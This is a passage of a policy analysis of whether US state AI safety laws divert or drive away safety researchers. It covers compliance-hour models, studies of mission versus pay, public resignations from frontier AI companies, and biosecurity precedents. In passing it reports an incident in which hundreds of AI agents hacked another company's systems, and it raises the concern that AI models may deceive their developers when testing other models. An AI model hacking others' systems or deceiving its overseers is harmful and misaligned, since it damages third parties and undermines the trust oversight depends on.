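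In US environmental reviews, delay can matter far more than the direct cost. A 2014 government report, cited in O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that federal environmental impact statements took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. Preparing one cost between $250,000 and $2 million, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a large construction project that long. A major project can't go ahead until the federal government has prepared the statement. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, by contrast, a company can publish its report on the day it releases the model, and no official has to approve the report or the model. Krishnan's argument is therefore weaker against the current state laws than against a licensing system.

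Neither writer measured anything. Alexander's factor of ten came from an unstated number of unnamed employees, and Krishnan gave no figures for how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down. Both were writing about whether rules would make America lose its lead over China, so they didn't need to ask whose time the rules would take up.

A slower company isn't necessarily bad for safety researchers, who might get two more weeks to study each model before its release. But when a release is waiting for the safety team, managers have a strong reason to move people from long-term research to the tests that are holding it up. Krishnan's friction then becomes task diversion, which would be worst at companies that release models often.

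Krishnan also wondered whether the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance, but he offered no evidence. One commenter on Strange Loop Canon disagreed, saying that current compliance work on frontier models, for example under the AI Act, is mostly applied research on evaluations, which people are "generally happy to do". The EU code's testing requirements support this description of the work, but the claim that people are happy to do it is one person's impression. If it is right, it is evidence against employer switching and entry deterrence. It is much weaker evidence against task diversion, because a researcher who enjoys testing a model for biological dangers still has less time to study deception.

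Testing is itself relevant to safety, so the field loses less than it would if that researcher spent the week filling in forms. Whether it loses anything overall depends on what she would have done otherwise. We would probably learn less from a tenth evaluation of much the same model than from a new method for detecting deception, but a company's first serious evaluation could easily be more useful than another research paper.

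### From training cost to staff time

Alexander's 1% is a share of the cost of a training run, so even if it's exactly right, we can't use it to work out how much of a safety team's time compliance takes. A training run costs billions of dollars, mostly for computing power, while a safety team might have a hundred people.

Let $T$ be the cost of a year's training and $c$ the cost of compliance as a share of it. Let $s$ be the part of the compliance cost that pays for safety researchers' time. If the company has $N$ safety researchers who each cost $w$ a year, then

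$$\text{share of safety staff time} = \frac{s \, c \, T}{w N}.$$

Take an invented company that spends $25 billion on training and employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million each. Compliance costs 1% of training, or $250 million. Most of this is for delays, computing power, lawyers and managers, and only 8% pays for safety researchers. The share of their time is

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.01 \times \$25{,}000\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ million} \times 100} = \frac{20}{100} = 20\%.$$

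Compliance costs the company $250 million, or 1% of its training budget, and takes up a fifth of its safety researchers' time. If lawyers and managers did more of the work, and only 0.8% of the $250 million paid for safety researchers, compliance would take up 2% of the researchers' time. If all of the money paid for safety researchers, the company would need 250 of them, two and a half times as many as it has. Compliance would cost 1% of the training budget in all three cases.

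Alexander's $25 million for testing alone is only 0.1% of the training cost, but it would pay for 25 researchers at the same price, a quarter of this team. Alexander's measure will also make compliance look cheaper as training gets more expensive. If the company's training run cost $75 billion instead, the same compliance work would fall from 1% to 0.33% of the budget, but the safety team would spend just as many hours on it.

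A more direct method is to add up the hours each task takes. Suppose the same company releases six models a year. Its researchers spend 150 hours on each public report, 80 hours on each of four summaries of internal risks, and 300 hours on the yearly review of the safety plan, for a total of 1,520 hours. A hundred people who each work 1,800 hours a year work 180,000 hours in total, so the paperwork takes about 0.8% of their time.

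Testing takes much more time. If ten researchers spend six 40-hour weeks testing each model, that adds 14,400 hours and brings the total to nearly 9% of the safety team's time. But if the company would have done nine-tenths of that testing anyway, the law adds only 1,440 hours of testing, and the total extra burden is about 1.6%. The same law at the same company could therefore appear to take up 0.8%, 1.6% or 9% of the team's time, so anyone who quotes a figure for compliance time should say whether it includes testing and whether it excludes work the company would have done without the law.

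The average amount of compliance work across American businesses is a poor guide to how much safety researchers would do, because accountants and lawyers do most of it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all regulatory tasks. In a company with 4,000 equally paid employees, that would equal the work of about 54 people. If a safety team of 100 did all of that work, it would lose more than half of its research time.

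OpenAI described the compliance burden that worries it in an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, but did not estimate the staff hours involved. Writing for the company, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that the EU code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering, and warned against creating an AI version of the state's environmental review law. If the requirements are that similar, most of the extra work in California would be rewriting existing results for a different reader, which is tedious but takes little research time.

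California gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard, but not the EU code, in place of its own incident reporting. It allows no substitute for the other duties. New York's law has a similar provision. Because its requirements for safety plans and public reports are nearly identical to California's, a company can probably use the same documents in both states.

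From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. This should help show whether incident reporting is occasional or regular work, but not how many hours each incident report took or who wrote it. Regulators could easily learn that by asking companies to state, with each filing, roughly how many hours safety researchers spent on it and how many of those they would have spent anyway. Companies might exaggerate, but even rough answers would be better than a percentage of the training budget.

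### Researchers outside the regulated companies

Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits have almost no direct duties under the state laws. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who uses, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. In 2023 that much computing power cost about $100 million, according to O'Keefe and Frazier, though the price is falling. A doctoral student who adjusts a company's open-weight model uses only a tiny fraction of it. Both laws count the original training when they measure the model's size, but whether the student is a developer depends on how much computing power the student has used.

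New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. SB 53 has no such exemption, and New York's doesn't cover independent nonprofits. These gaps hardly matter at present, because few universities or nonprofits could afford to train a model that large. They could matter if computing power became much cheaper and the states left the threshold unchanged. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions.

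The effects through companies are probably larger. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, explained why it expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing the open models that outside researchers study. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies. The group also feared that developers would be liable for whatever others did with their models.

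These objections mostly don't apply to the laws that passed. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and its penalties are for a company's own failures, such as not publishing a report or not following its safety plan. New York's law doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, and a developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm. A company may still hesitate to release an open model, because it must publish a risk assessment and can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, but this is a much smaller deterrent than liability for every copy.

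Some provisions should make outside research easier. Under both state laws, sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so a company can give outside testers an unfinished model without first publishing a report. The EU code goes further and requires that outside evaluators get adequate access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, which researchers who depend on public products rarely see. In return, the evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules, which may prevent them from publishing what they find.

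SB 53 also revives SB 1047's proposal for a public computing cluster. It creates a 14-member group, including university representatives, to plan the cluster, but only if the state provides money for it. Academic safety researchers would benefit only if the state then built the cluster and let them use it.

### Could AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply. They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, so the argument isn't simply a case for more rules. They expect AI to write transparency reports, track changes in the law and correspond with regulators. They also expect it to do some technical work, such as running standard safety tests and searching another model for weaknesses.

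AI will help safety researchers much more if it takes over testing before paperwork, since testing probably takes up most of the hours they spend on compliance. If it only fills in forms, it will mostly save lawyers' time. In the invented company above, automating half of the testing would save the safety team 7,200 hours a year, while automating all the paperwork would save 1,520.

Some compliance tasks will be hard to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier mention tests that inherently need human participants, the physical security of data centres, and rules that impose a fixed waiting period, which faster software can't shorten. They also note that tests of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon still rely heavily on human experts. And if the worry is that AI models may deceive their developers, a company can't trust one model's report that another is safe without further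 checks. Researchers would have to check the model doing the testing, which might take as much skill as running the tests themselves.

For laws that haven't passed yet, O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law would restrict the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect only when the US Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per test. This would protect safety teams from a sudden increase in work, but, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, it could leave the public without protection if dangerous models arrived before the tool did.

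AI will also speed up research, so each hour still spent on compliance will take away more research than before. Suppose a researcher spends 8 of her 40 weekly hours on compliance, and AI makes her twice as fast at everything. Compliance now takes four hours, or 10% of her time instead of 20%. But she could have done twice as much research in those four hours as before, so she loses as much research as she did when compliance took eight. Her total research output still rises from 32 to 72 hours' worth, measured at her old speed. If faster development also leads her company to release twice as many models, each with its own tests and report, compliance will take eight hours a week again.

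## Whether an employer's mission attracts and keeps researchers

Whether a safety researcher quits over a few hours of compliance work a week depends on what else the job offers. For many, that includes the belief that their work makes AI less dangerous. If that belief matters a lot to them, a modest amount of paperwork won't outweigh it. But if they lose it, they could leave even a company that has no paperwork.

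### A rule for choosing a job

Suppose a researcher puts a dollar value on everything she likes and dislikes about a job. She takes it if

$$w + m - d > A,$$

where $w$ is yearly pay, $m$ is the value she puts on the employer's mission, $d$ is the cost to her of the tasks she dislikes, and $A$ is the value of her best alternative, worked out in the same way. The mission can have a negative value if she thinks the employer does harm.

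In an invented example, she has offers from a frontier developer and from a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Value of the mission to her | +$50,000 | +$340,000 |
| Cost of disliked tasks | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $620,000 | $580,000 |

She joins the company because the job is worth $40,000 more to her than her alternative. Suppose a law then adds four hours of paperwork a week. At $7,500 for each weekly hour, the figure from the earlier invented survey, the job becomes worth $30,000 less to her, and she stays. Six hours would make it worth $45,000 less, and she would leave.

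Suppose instead that there is no new law, but the company breaks a safety promise and she comes to think it does more harm than good. If the value of its mission to her falls from +$50,000 to −$50,000, she leaves, even though her paperwork hasn't increased. Paperwork would have to take up more than 13 extra hours a week to reduce the job's value to her by the same $100,000.

A law can also make the mission more valuable to her, for example by making it harder for the company to drop its safety promises. The law drives her out only if the added burden of tasks she dislikes exceeds the mission's added value by more than her $40,000 margin. Researchers with smaller margins would leave sooner, and nobody knows how many there are.

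### Biologists who gave up pay for science

The best-known estimate of how much pay scientists give up for work they care about comes from Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999). Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral fellowships and looking for permanent jobs, and asked them for the details of every offer they had received.

Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist. Comparing different scientists' salaries would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. Suppose a biologist can earn $75,000 at a company that forbids her to publish or $57,000 at one that allows it. Her talent is the same in both cases, so the $18,000 gap is better evidence of what the freedom to publish costs her than a gap between two people's salaries would be.

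His salary analysis used 123 offers, which averaged a little over $60,000. Across different people, offers that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference that could easily be chance. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. This gap remained when he controlled for stock options, bonuses, promotion prospects and type of employer. It became smaller and only marginally significant when he left out university jobs.

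The estimate is less solid than its fame suggests, because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing and at most about a dozen forbade it. But Stern found a similar pattern when he asked people to rank their offers. Only 16 of the 53 who did so ranked the best-paid job first for freedom to choose projects.

The biologists accepted lower salaries for the freedom to do science, which is different from a mission to prevent harm. That freedom may be more relevant than mission to task diversion, because compliance work takes time from a researcher's own projects. If a rule stopped safety researchers from choosing what to study, some might mind it as much as a large pay cut. A rule that takes a few hours a week leaves most of that freedom intact, and Stern's data don't show how much salary people would give up to keep the rest.

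### Experiments with social-purpose messages

Other economists have tested the effect of an employer's purpose more directly, by telling only some job applicants that the employer does good. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two such experiments in online job markets, on applicants who didn't know they were in a study.

In the first, 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, stated the lowest pay they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. Those who had read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. The 11% difference was only marginally significant. The reduction was much larger among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without reading about the gifts, they wanted about 7 cents more than other workers, and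 reading about them removed about 6 cents of that premium.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who had read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids account for part of the gap. After Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for the bidders' characteristics, the difference was about $33. The message they read also mentioned excellent service to customers, and she couldn't separate the effect of that phrase from the rest.

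Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the charity message. Those who took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that workers accepted lower pay partly because they expected the employer to treat them fairly. If the same is true of AI researchers, a company that lost its staff's trust would lose this pay advantage even if its official mission stayed the same.

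WFAE (2019), a radio station in North Carolina, reported a larger effect on recruitment. The economists Hedblom, Hickman and List hired people through their own company to analyse pictures from Google Street View. When the company advertised that it helped disadvantaged children, 25% more people applied. To attract as many applicants through pay alone, it would have had to raise the wage from $11 an hour to almost $15. The people who responded to the message also worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

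In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer used a social-responsibility message. A mission may therefore attract more applicants without making them work better.

### Would this hold at a million dollars?

These workers earned cents, tens of dollars or, in Stern's study, ordinary professional salaries. How far the results apply to frontier developers depends on whether people give up a fixed share of their pay for a mission or a fixed amount. Suppose someone earning $60,000 gives up a quarter of her pay, or $15,000. Someone earning $1 million would give up $250,000 if the share is fixed, but only $15,000, or 1.5% of her pay, if the amount is fixed.

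There is good reason to expect people to give up something closer to a fixed share of their pay. An extra $15,000 matters much less to someone who already has a million, so she should be willing to give up more dollars for the same satisfaction. But the people who care most about a mission may already have turned down the best-paid jobs, so those who remain in them would give up less. Even a quarter of pay wouldn't cover the pay gap in the most extreme cases. In 2021 an AI researcher at the 99th percentile earned about $1.5 million more in industry than in a university, far more than a quarter of the industry salary.

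The experiments also tested messages on people who knew almost nothing about the employer. A researcher who has spent three years at OpenAI or Anthropic has seen how the company behaves, so a new mission statement would probably affect her less than it would a stranger, and what she sees at work could affect her far more than any message. The experiments are good evidence that purpose can be worth money, but a poor guide to how much it is worth to a senior safety researcher.

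### What researchers said when they resigned

Public resignations are the most direct evidence of why individual researchers left frontier developers. Several came from OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May, wrote on X that safety had come second to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employees who defended SB 1047 that August, had also left because they no longer trusted the company.

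Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week of each other in February 2026 and warned of the risks. A larger wave of resignations followed in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, who attracted the most attention, had spent three years researching model training, not safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were locked in a race to build superintelligence first.

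Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he blamed competition, which he said pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He didn't single out Anthropic, and thought it was partly luck that its models hadn't caused an incident as severe as OpenAI's. (In that incident, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.)

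Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time. He had enjoyed working there and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported his view that AI could do such harm within five years. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reported Chughtai's fear that AI was advancing faster than alignment research, which studies how to make AI reliably do what people intend.

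The table gives the main reason for each departure and, where known, what the person did next. It leaves out the February resignations, which Barrett described as a group.

| Person and employer | Left | Main stated reason | Distrust of the employer? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | 2024 | Safety came second to products | Yes | Anthropic |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | 2024 | No longer trusted the company | Yes | Campaigned for SB 1047 |
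| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2024 | No longer trusted the company | Yes | Campaigned for SB 1047 |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | 2026 | The whole industry is racing and underinvests in safety | No | METR |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | 2026 | The risks of advanced AI are too high | No | METR |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acts responsibly | Yes | Decided to leave the industry |
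| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | 2026 | AI is advancing faster than alignment research | No | – |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | 2026 | The company's culture is broken | Yes | – |

None of the eight is reported to have named compliance work as a reason. Five named distrust of their employer, and the other three were worried about the industry or the technology as a whole.

Robinson is especially relevant because he did the kind of work that safety laws now require. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. If compliance work drove people out, he would be among the first to go, but he complained that the company was too careless. OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, and in an essay for *The Atlantic* he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures"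 (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted the rigour expected of a nuclear power plant, which would surely mean more procedure. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's case is weaker evidence that a law would have kept him. He told NPR that the problem was the culture (Simon 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), and The News International reports that he didn't blame a missing rule. A law that requires a company to publish a report can't easily make managers care about what the report contains.

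Benton, by contrast, asked for more regulation. He wanted stricter duties to report incidents and near misses, minimum standards for companies' safety plans, and independent checks that companies meet them. Those rules would probably create more compliance work for the safety staff still at his old employer.

A test of employer switching would count Benton and Engels as two researchers who moved from covered to uncovered employers less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Employment records wouldn't show that one of them wanted stricter rules or that both kept doing safety work.

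### Who resigns in public

Eight people are too few to establish what is typical, even if they were a random sample. Three of them left in 2024, before any of the state laws existed, so only five could have complained about complying with those laws. If 45% of all departures were due to compliance, a random sample of five would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The calculation is

$$(1 - 0.45)^5 \approx 0.05.$$

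The sample is also far from random. Someone who thinks her employer is endangering humanity has a reason to say so publicly, and newspapers have a reason to print it. Few people would write an essay about leaving over paperwork. In an invented example, 100 researchers leave their jobs: 20 because they distrust the company, 20 because of paperwork, and 60 for pay, family or other ordinary reasons. If half of the first group explain themselves in public but only one in 20 of the second group do, newspapers will report ten resignations over distrust and one over paperwork, even though the two reasons were equally common.

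The public record could instead understate distrust, though it probably doesn't. People who distrust the company they leave may keep quiet because they own its shares, have signed confidentiality agreements or want to work in the industry again. But people who leave for ordinary reasons probably keep quiet at least as often, since few announce that they left for a higher salary. Nobody has measured this.

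Benton wrote that he had planned to explain his decision to leave at some point, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. A cluster of public statements in one month can therefore come from departures that would otherwise have drawn little attention, so it isn't evidence of a sudden rise in exits.

Some researchers leave because they are fired. OpenAI fired three employees around the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the reports describes them as safety researchers. The field is so small that three dismissals could noticeably change its exit rate for the year.

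The public record of departures also omits everyone who shared these concerns and stayed. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Neither resigned, which shows that believing the industry is dangerous isn't enough to make a safety researcher leave. A list of people who left for that reason therefore can't show how strong the reason is.

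A better source would be a confidential exit survey, run by an outside body, in which every safety researcher who leaves a frontier developer ranks the same list of reasons for leaving. The list would need to include compliance, distrust, pay, computing power, burnout and family. The survey should also go to a matched group of researchers who stayed, since many of them may have the same complaints.

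### Companies with a good reputation also lose people

If a mission keeps researchers, a company known for caring about safety should lose fewer of them. Anthropic has long presented itself as the frontier developer most concerned with safety, and Nolan notes that it had largely avoided the public criticism that OpenAI received from departing staff. But it lost safety staff in February 2026 and Benton in August, and in September it lost Coxon, who had previously left OpenAI. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon has decided to leave the industry.

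A handful of departures doesn't show that the reputation is worthless, because it is weak evidence about retention unless we know how many safety researchers each company employs and how many leave quietly. Anthropic also attracted Leike and Coxon from OpenAI, as one would expect if its reputation helped it recruit.

A reputation for safety may even make some departures more likely, because it attracts people who value the mission highly, and some of them accept less pay than they could get elsewhere. For example, two researchers might each have a competing offer of $600,000. One earns $700,000 and doesn't care about the mission. The other earns $550,000 and values the mission at $150,000, so both are $100,000 better off staying. If the company disappoints them on safety and the mission loses all its value, the second researcher would be $50,000 better off leaving, while nothing changes for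 the first.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a safety mission and sells no AI products. Several of its employees have nonetheless taken leave for mental health reasons or sought counselling, according to a September 2026 *Financial Times* report relayed in a Korean newspaper article, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter cited the intense testing before each new generation of models and how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

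The report doesn't say what share of the staff this was, or whether it was higher than in other demanding jobs, but it suggests that people can burn out on work they believe in. A law that requires companies to test each model before release could put their safety teams under similar pressure. A count of hours wouldn't fully show the strain, because six weeks of testing spread over a year is much easier to bear than six weeks of testing to a deadline, again and again.

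Other researchers may work at AI companies for reasons unrelated to the mission. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, along with favourable terms for collecting their shares and considerable freedom to speak in public. Access to technology is another attraction. Frazier notes that staff at the companies work with models months ahead of those the public can use. He cites OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its median researcher.

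For a safety researcher, computing power and the mission are hard to separate as reasons for joining a company. Someone who wants to know whether the newest model deceives its developer can find out much sooner inside the company that built it. If she says she joined for the computing power, she may mean that the company was the best place to do safety work. A generous salary is easier to distinguish from the mission, but people rarely have to choose between them when one employer offers both.

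### Does supporting regulation help a company keep its staff?

In October 2026 an OpenAI investor told Axios that AI companies' chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Two years earlier, OpenAI had told California nearly the opposite, warning that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state.

The investor was anonymous and, as far as the article shows, offered no figures. But investors usually have reason to dislike rules that cost their companies money, so the remark is stronger evidence than it would be from a campaigner for regulation. It also fits what researchers and other employees told Curi, who reports that they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.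 Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

There are other explanations for the change. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi's sources close to the companies described executives who saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Either reason could have led OpenAI to change its position even if its researchers' opinions had little influence. And nobody has shown that fewer researchers left after the company began to support these bills.

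Even if the investor is right, the remark is about what a company says in public. A chief executive can endorse an audit bill that never passes, which takes none of the safety team's time. The effect of an actual law would depend on both any benefit researchers get from working under binding rules and the hours they lose to compliance.

Benton's account suggests why safety researchers might value binding rules. He writes that many of them feel their companies are trapped, because if one company stops, less conscientious people take its place, and if it continues, its staff may take part in enormous harm. No employer, however sincere, can solve this alone, but a rule that applied to every frontier developer could, and it would raise the value of the mission at all of them.

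SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do only a little of this. They make companies publish safety plans and follow them (from January 2027 in New York), which should reassure a researcher who fears that her employer will quietly abandon its promises. They don't limit the pace of AI development, so they do almost nothing for a researcher who wants it to slow down. Coxon, Benton and Engels, who were all worried about the pace, left after SB 53 took effect. Their departures are weak evidence that a law as mild as SB 53 isn't enough to keep such people, but they aren't evidence that the law drove them away.

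### Should safety researchers leave frontier companies?

In his October appeal, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies because, he argued, safety work inside them isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. This differs from the reason opponents of regulation have in mind. He didn't expect governments to regulate adequately in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

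Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it needs people like them, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest in recruiting them doesn't make his argument wrong.

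Staff who stay can influence what a company does, as OpenAI's change of position on regulation may show. They can also warn the public with the authority of people who see the unreleased models, as Hubinger and Marks did. If all the cautious people left, the company would still build its next model, but less cautious people would test it. This would reverse the selection effect Belrose predicted for a pause, in which the least careful researchers leave, and it could be worse for safety inside the companies.

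Coxon gave a less flattering account of why people stay. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he described colleagues as nearly resigned, accepting that the race is happening and trying to make their own work as safe as they can. Bengio admitted to something similar in his own past, when he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If they are right, staying in a job is poor evidence that a researcher has weighed the alternatives and found them worse.

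Whether a safety researcher should leave a company for a nonprofit depends a lot on who would fill each job without her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she does 10 units of useful safety work a year at the company and that her replacement would do 7. If she leaves, the company loses 3 units. At the nonprofit, she would do only 6 units because she would have weaker access to models. If the nonprofit would otherwise leave the job empty, her move adds 6 units there, for a net gain of 3, so she should go. If it would otherwise hire someone who does 5, her move adds only 1 unit there, for a net loss of 2, so she should stay.

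The comparison leaves out any harm she does by helping the company compete. Bengio asked staff to think honestly about whether their work helps bring humanity closer to disaster. Some who stay think less careful people would replace them. The two sides could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether she should leave.

A choice that makes sense for one researcher may not make sense for everyone. A company can replace one person with someone nearly as good, but it couldn't replace a whole team, because there are only about 600 technical safety researchers in the world. The first few departures might do the company little harm and greatly strengthen an outside evaluator. If half the team followed, the company might be unable to test its next model properly, and the evaluators might not have enough jobs for them all.

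Researchers would have less reason to stay at AI companies if outsiders had better access to the companies' models. The EU code already requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate access. According to IT之家, Anthropic has promised such evaluators permanent access at the same level as its employees. If other companies did the same, a researcher could move to METR and still study the newest models. Rules that improve outside access could increase departures from the regulated companies without reducing safety research. Whistleblower protections such as SB 53's encourage researchers to stay by making it safer to object from inside.

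## What happened when other sciences were regulated

AI safety laws are too new to have had much visible effect on researchers' careers, but other sciences have had strict rules for decades. Two cases from biology are especially useful because researchers could compare a regulated field with a similar one that the rule didn't cover. A third case comes from American universities, where surveys have asked how much research time is spent on paperwork.

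### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using faked laboratory letterhead. No law prohibited him from having them. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes the rules that followed. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and co-chaired the committee behind the first of those rules, so he isn't a neutral judge.

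From 1997, American laboratories had to register before they shipped or received any microbe or toxin on a government list. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress required laboratories to register even if they only possessed one. Inspectors could now visit, and everyone who handled a listed microbe or toxin had to give fingerprints and pass a security check.

The scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that these rules might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more exposed to attacks and epidemics. Their concern is very close to the worry that AI safety laws will hold back safety research.

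Dias and colleagues tested the warning in 2010 by counting papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both on the list. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, for comparison. The table uses their figures as Morse reports them, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
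|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole rise. After dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase, the cost per paper still rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The same rules applied to both, so such a large gap suggests that something else also raised the cost, at least for anthrax.

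The Scientist reported the anthrax figures from Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Morse is more cautious about blaming the laws. He points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money funded, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of working with them in high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their own salaries to grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

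Funding for the field rose sharply at the same time. The annual number of papers on the regulated organisms rose markedly after the rules took effect. Anthrax papers cost 5.7 times as much as before, so their number can have grown only if funding grew by more than that. Some of the new money probably went into buildings, equipment and training, which take years to lead to papers. We would therefore expect a sudden funding boom to reduce the number of papers per dollar even without new rules.

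The findings on how many scientists entered and left the field are more encouraging. Several high-profile scientists announced that they would give up work on listed agents rather than meet the legal requirements. But Dias and colleagues found an influx of new scientists, even after allowing for the extra funding, and no such influx into research on *Klebsiella*. Many of the newcomers soon left. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees, but nobody asked them why they left, and the rules may have put some of them off.

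This is moderate evidence against the idea that regulation deters people from entering a field, since a rule much stricter than SB 53 didn't stop people from joining a field that had plenty of money. It also shows why departures need to be counted as well as arrivals. If 100 people join a field and 80 leave within three years, only 20 remain to become experienced researchers.

The evidence on task diversion comes mostly from surveys. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers who worked with listed agents said they had used research money for required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Nearly everyone Dias and colleagues interviewed by phone complained about the extra paperwork. None of these surveys measured hours, so we can't tell how much time the typical scientist lost.

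Researchers who complain about a rule may still support it. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. AI safety researchers have less reason for that fear under SB 53, because its penalties fall on the company.

Part of the burden arose because the government at first applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made it hard to do legitimate research on the less dangerous ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered a separate tier for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel picked 13 for it. AI laws have made a similar, cruder distinction from the start by exempting models below a computing threshold.

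### Stem cells and federal money

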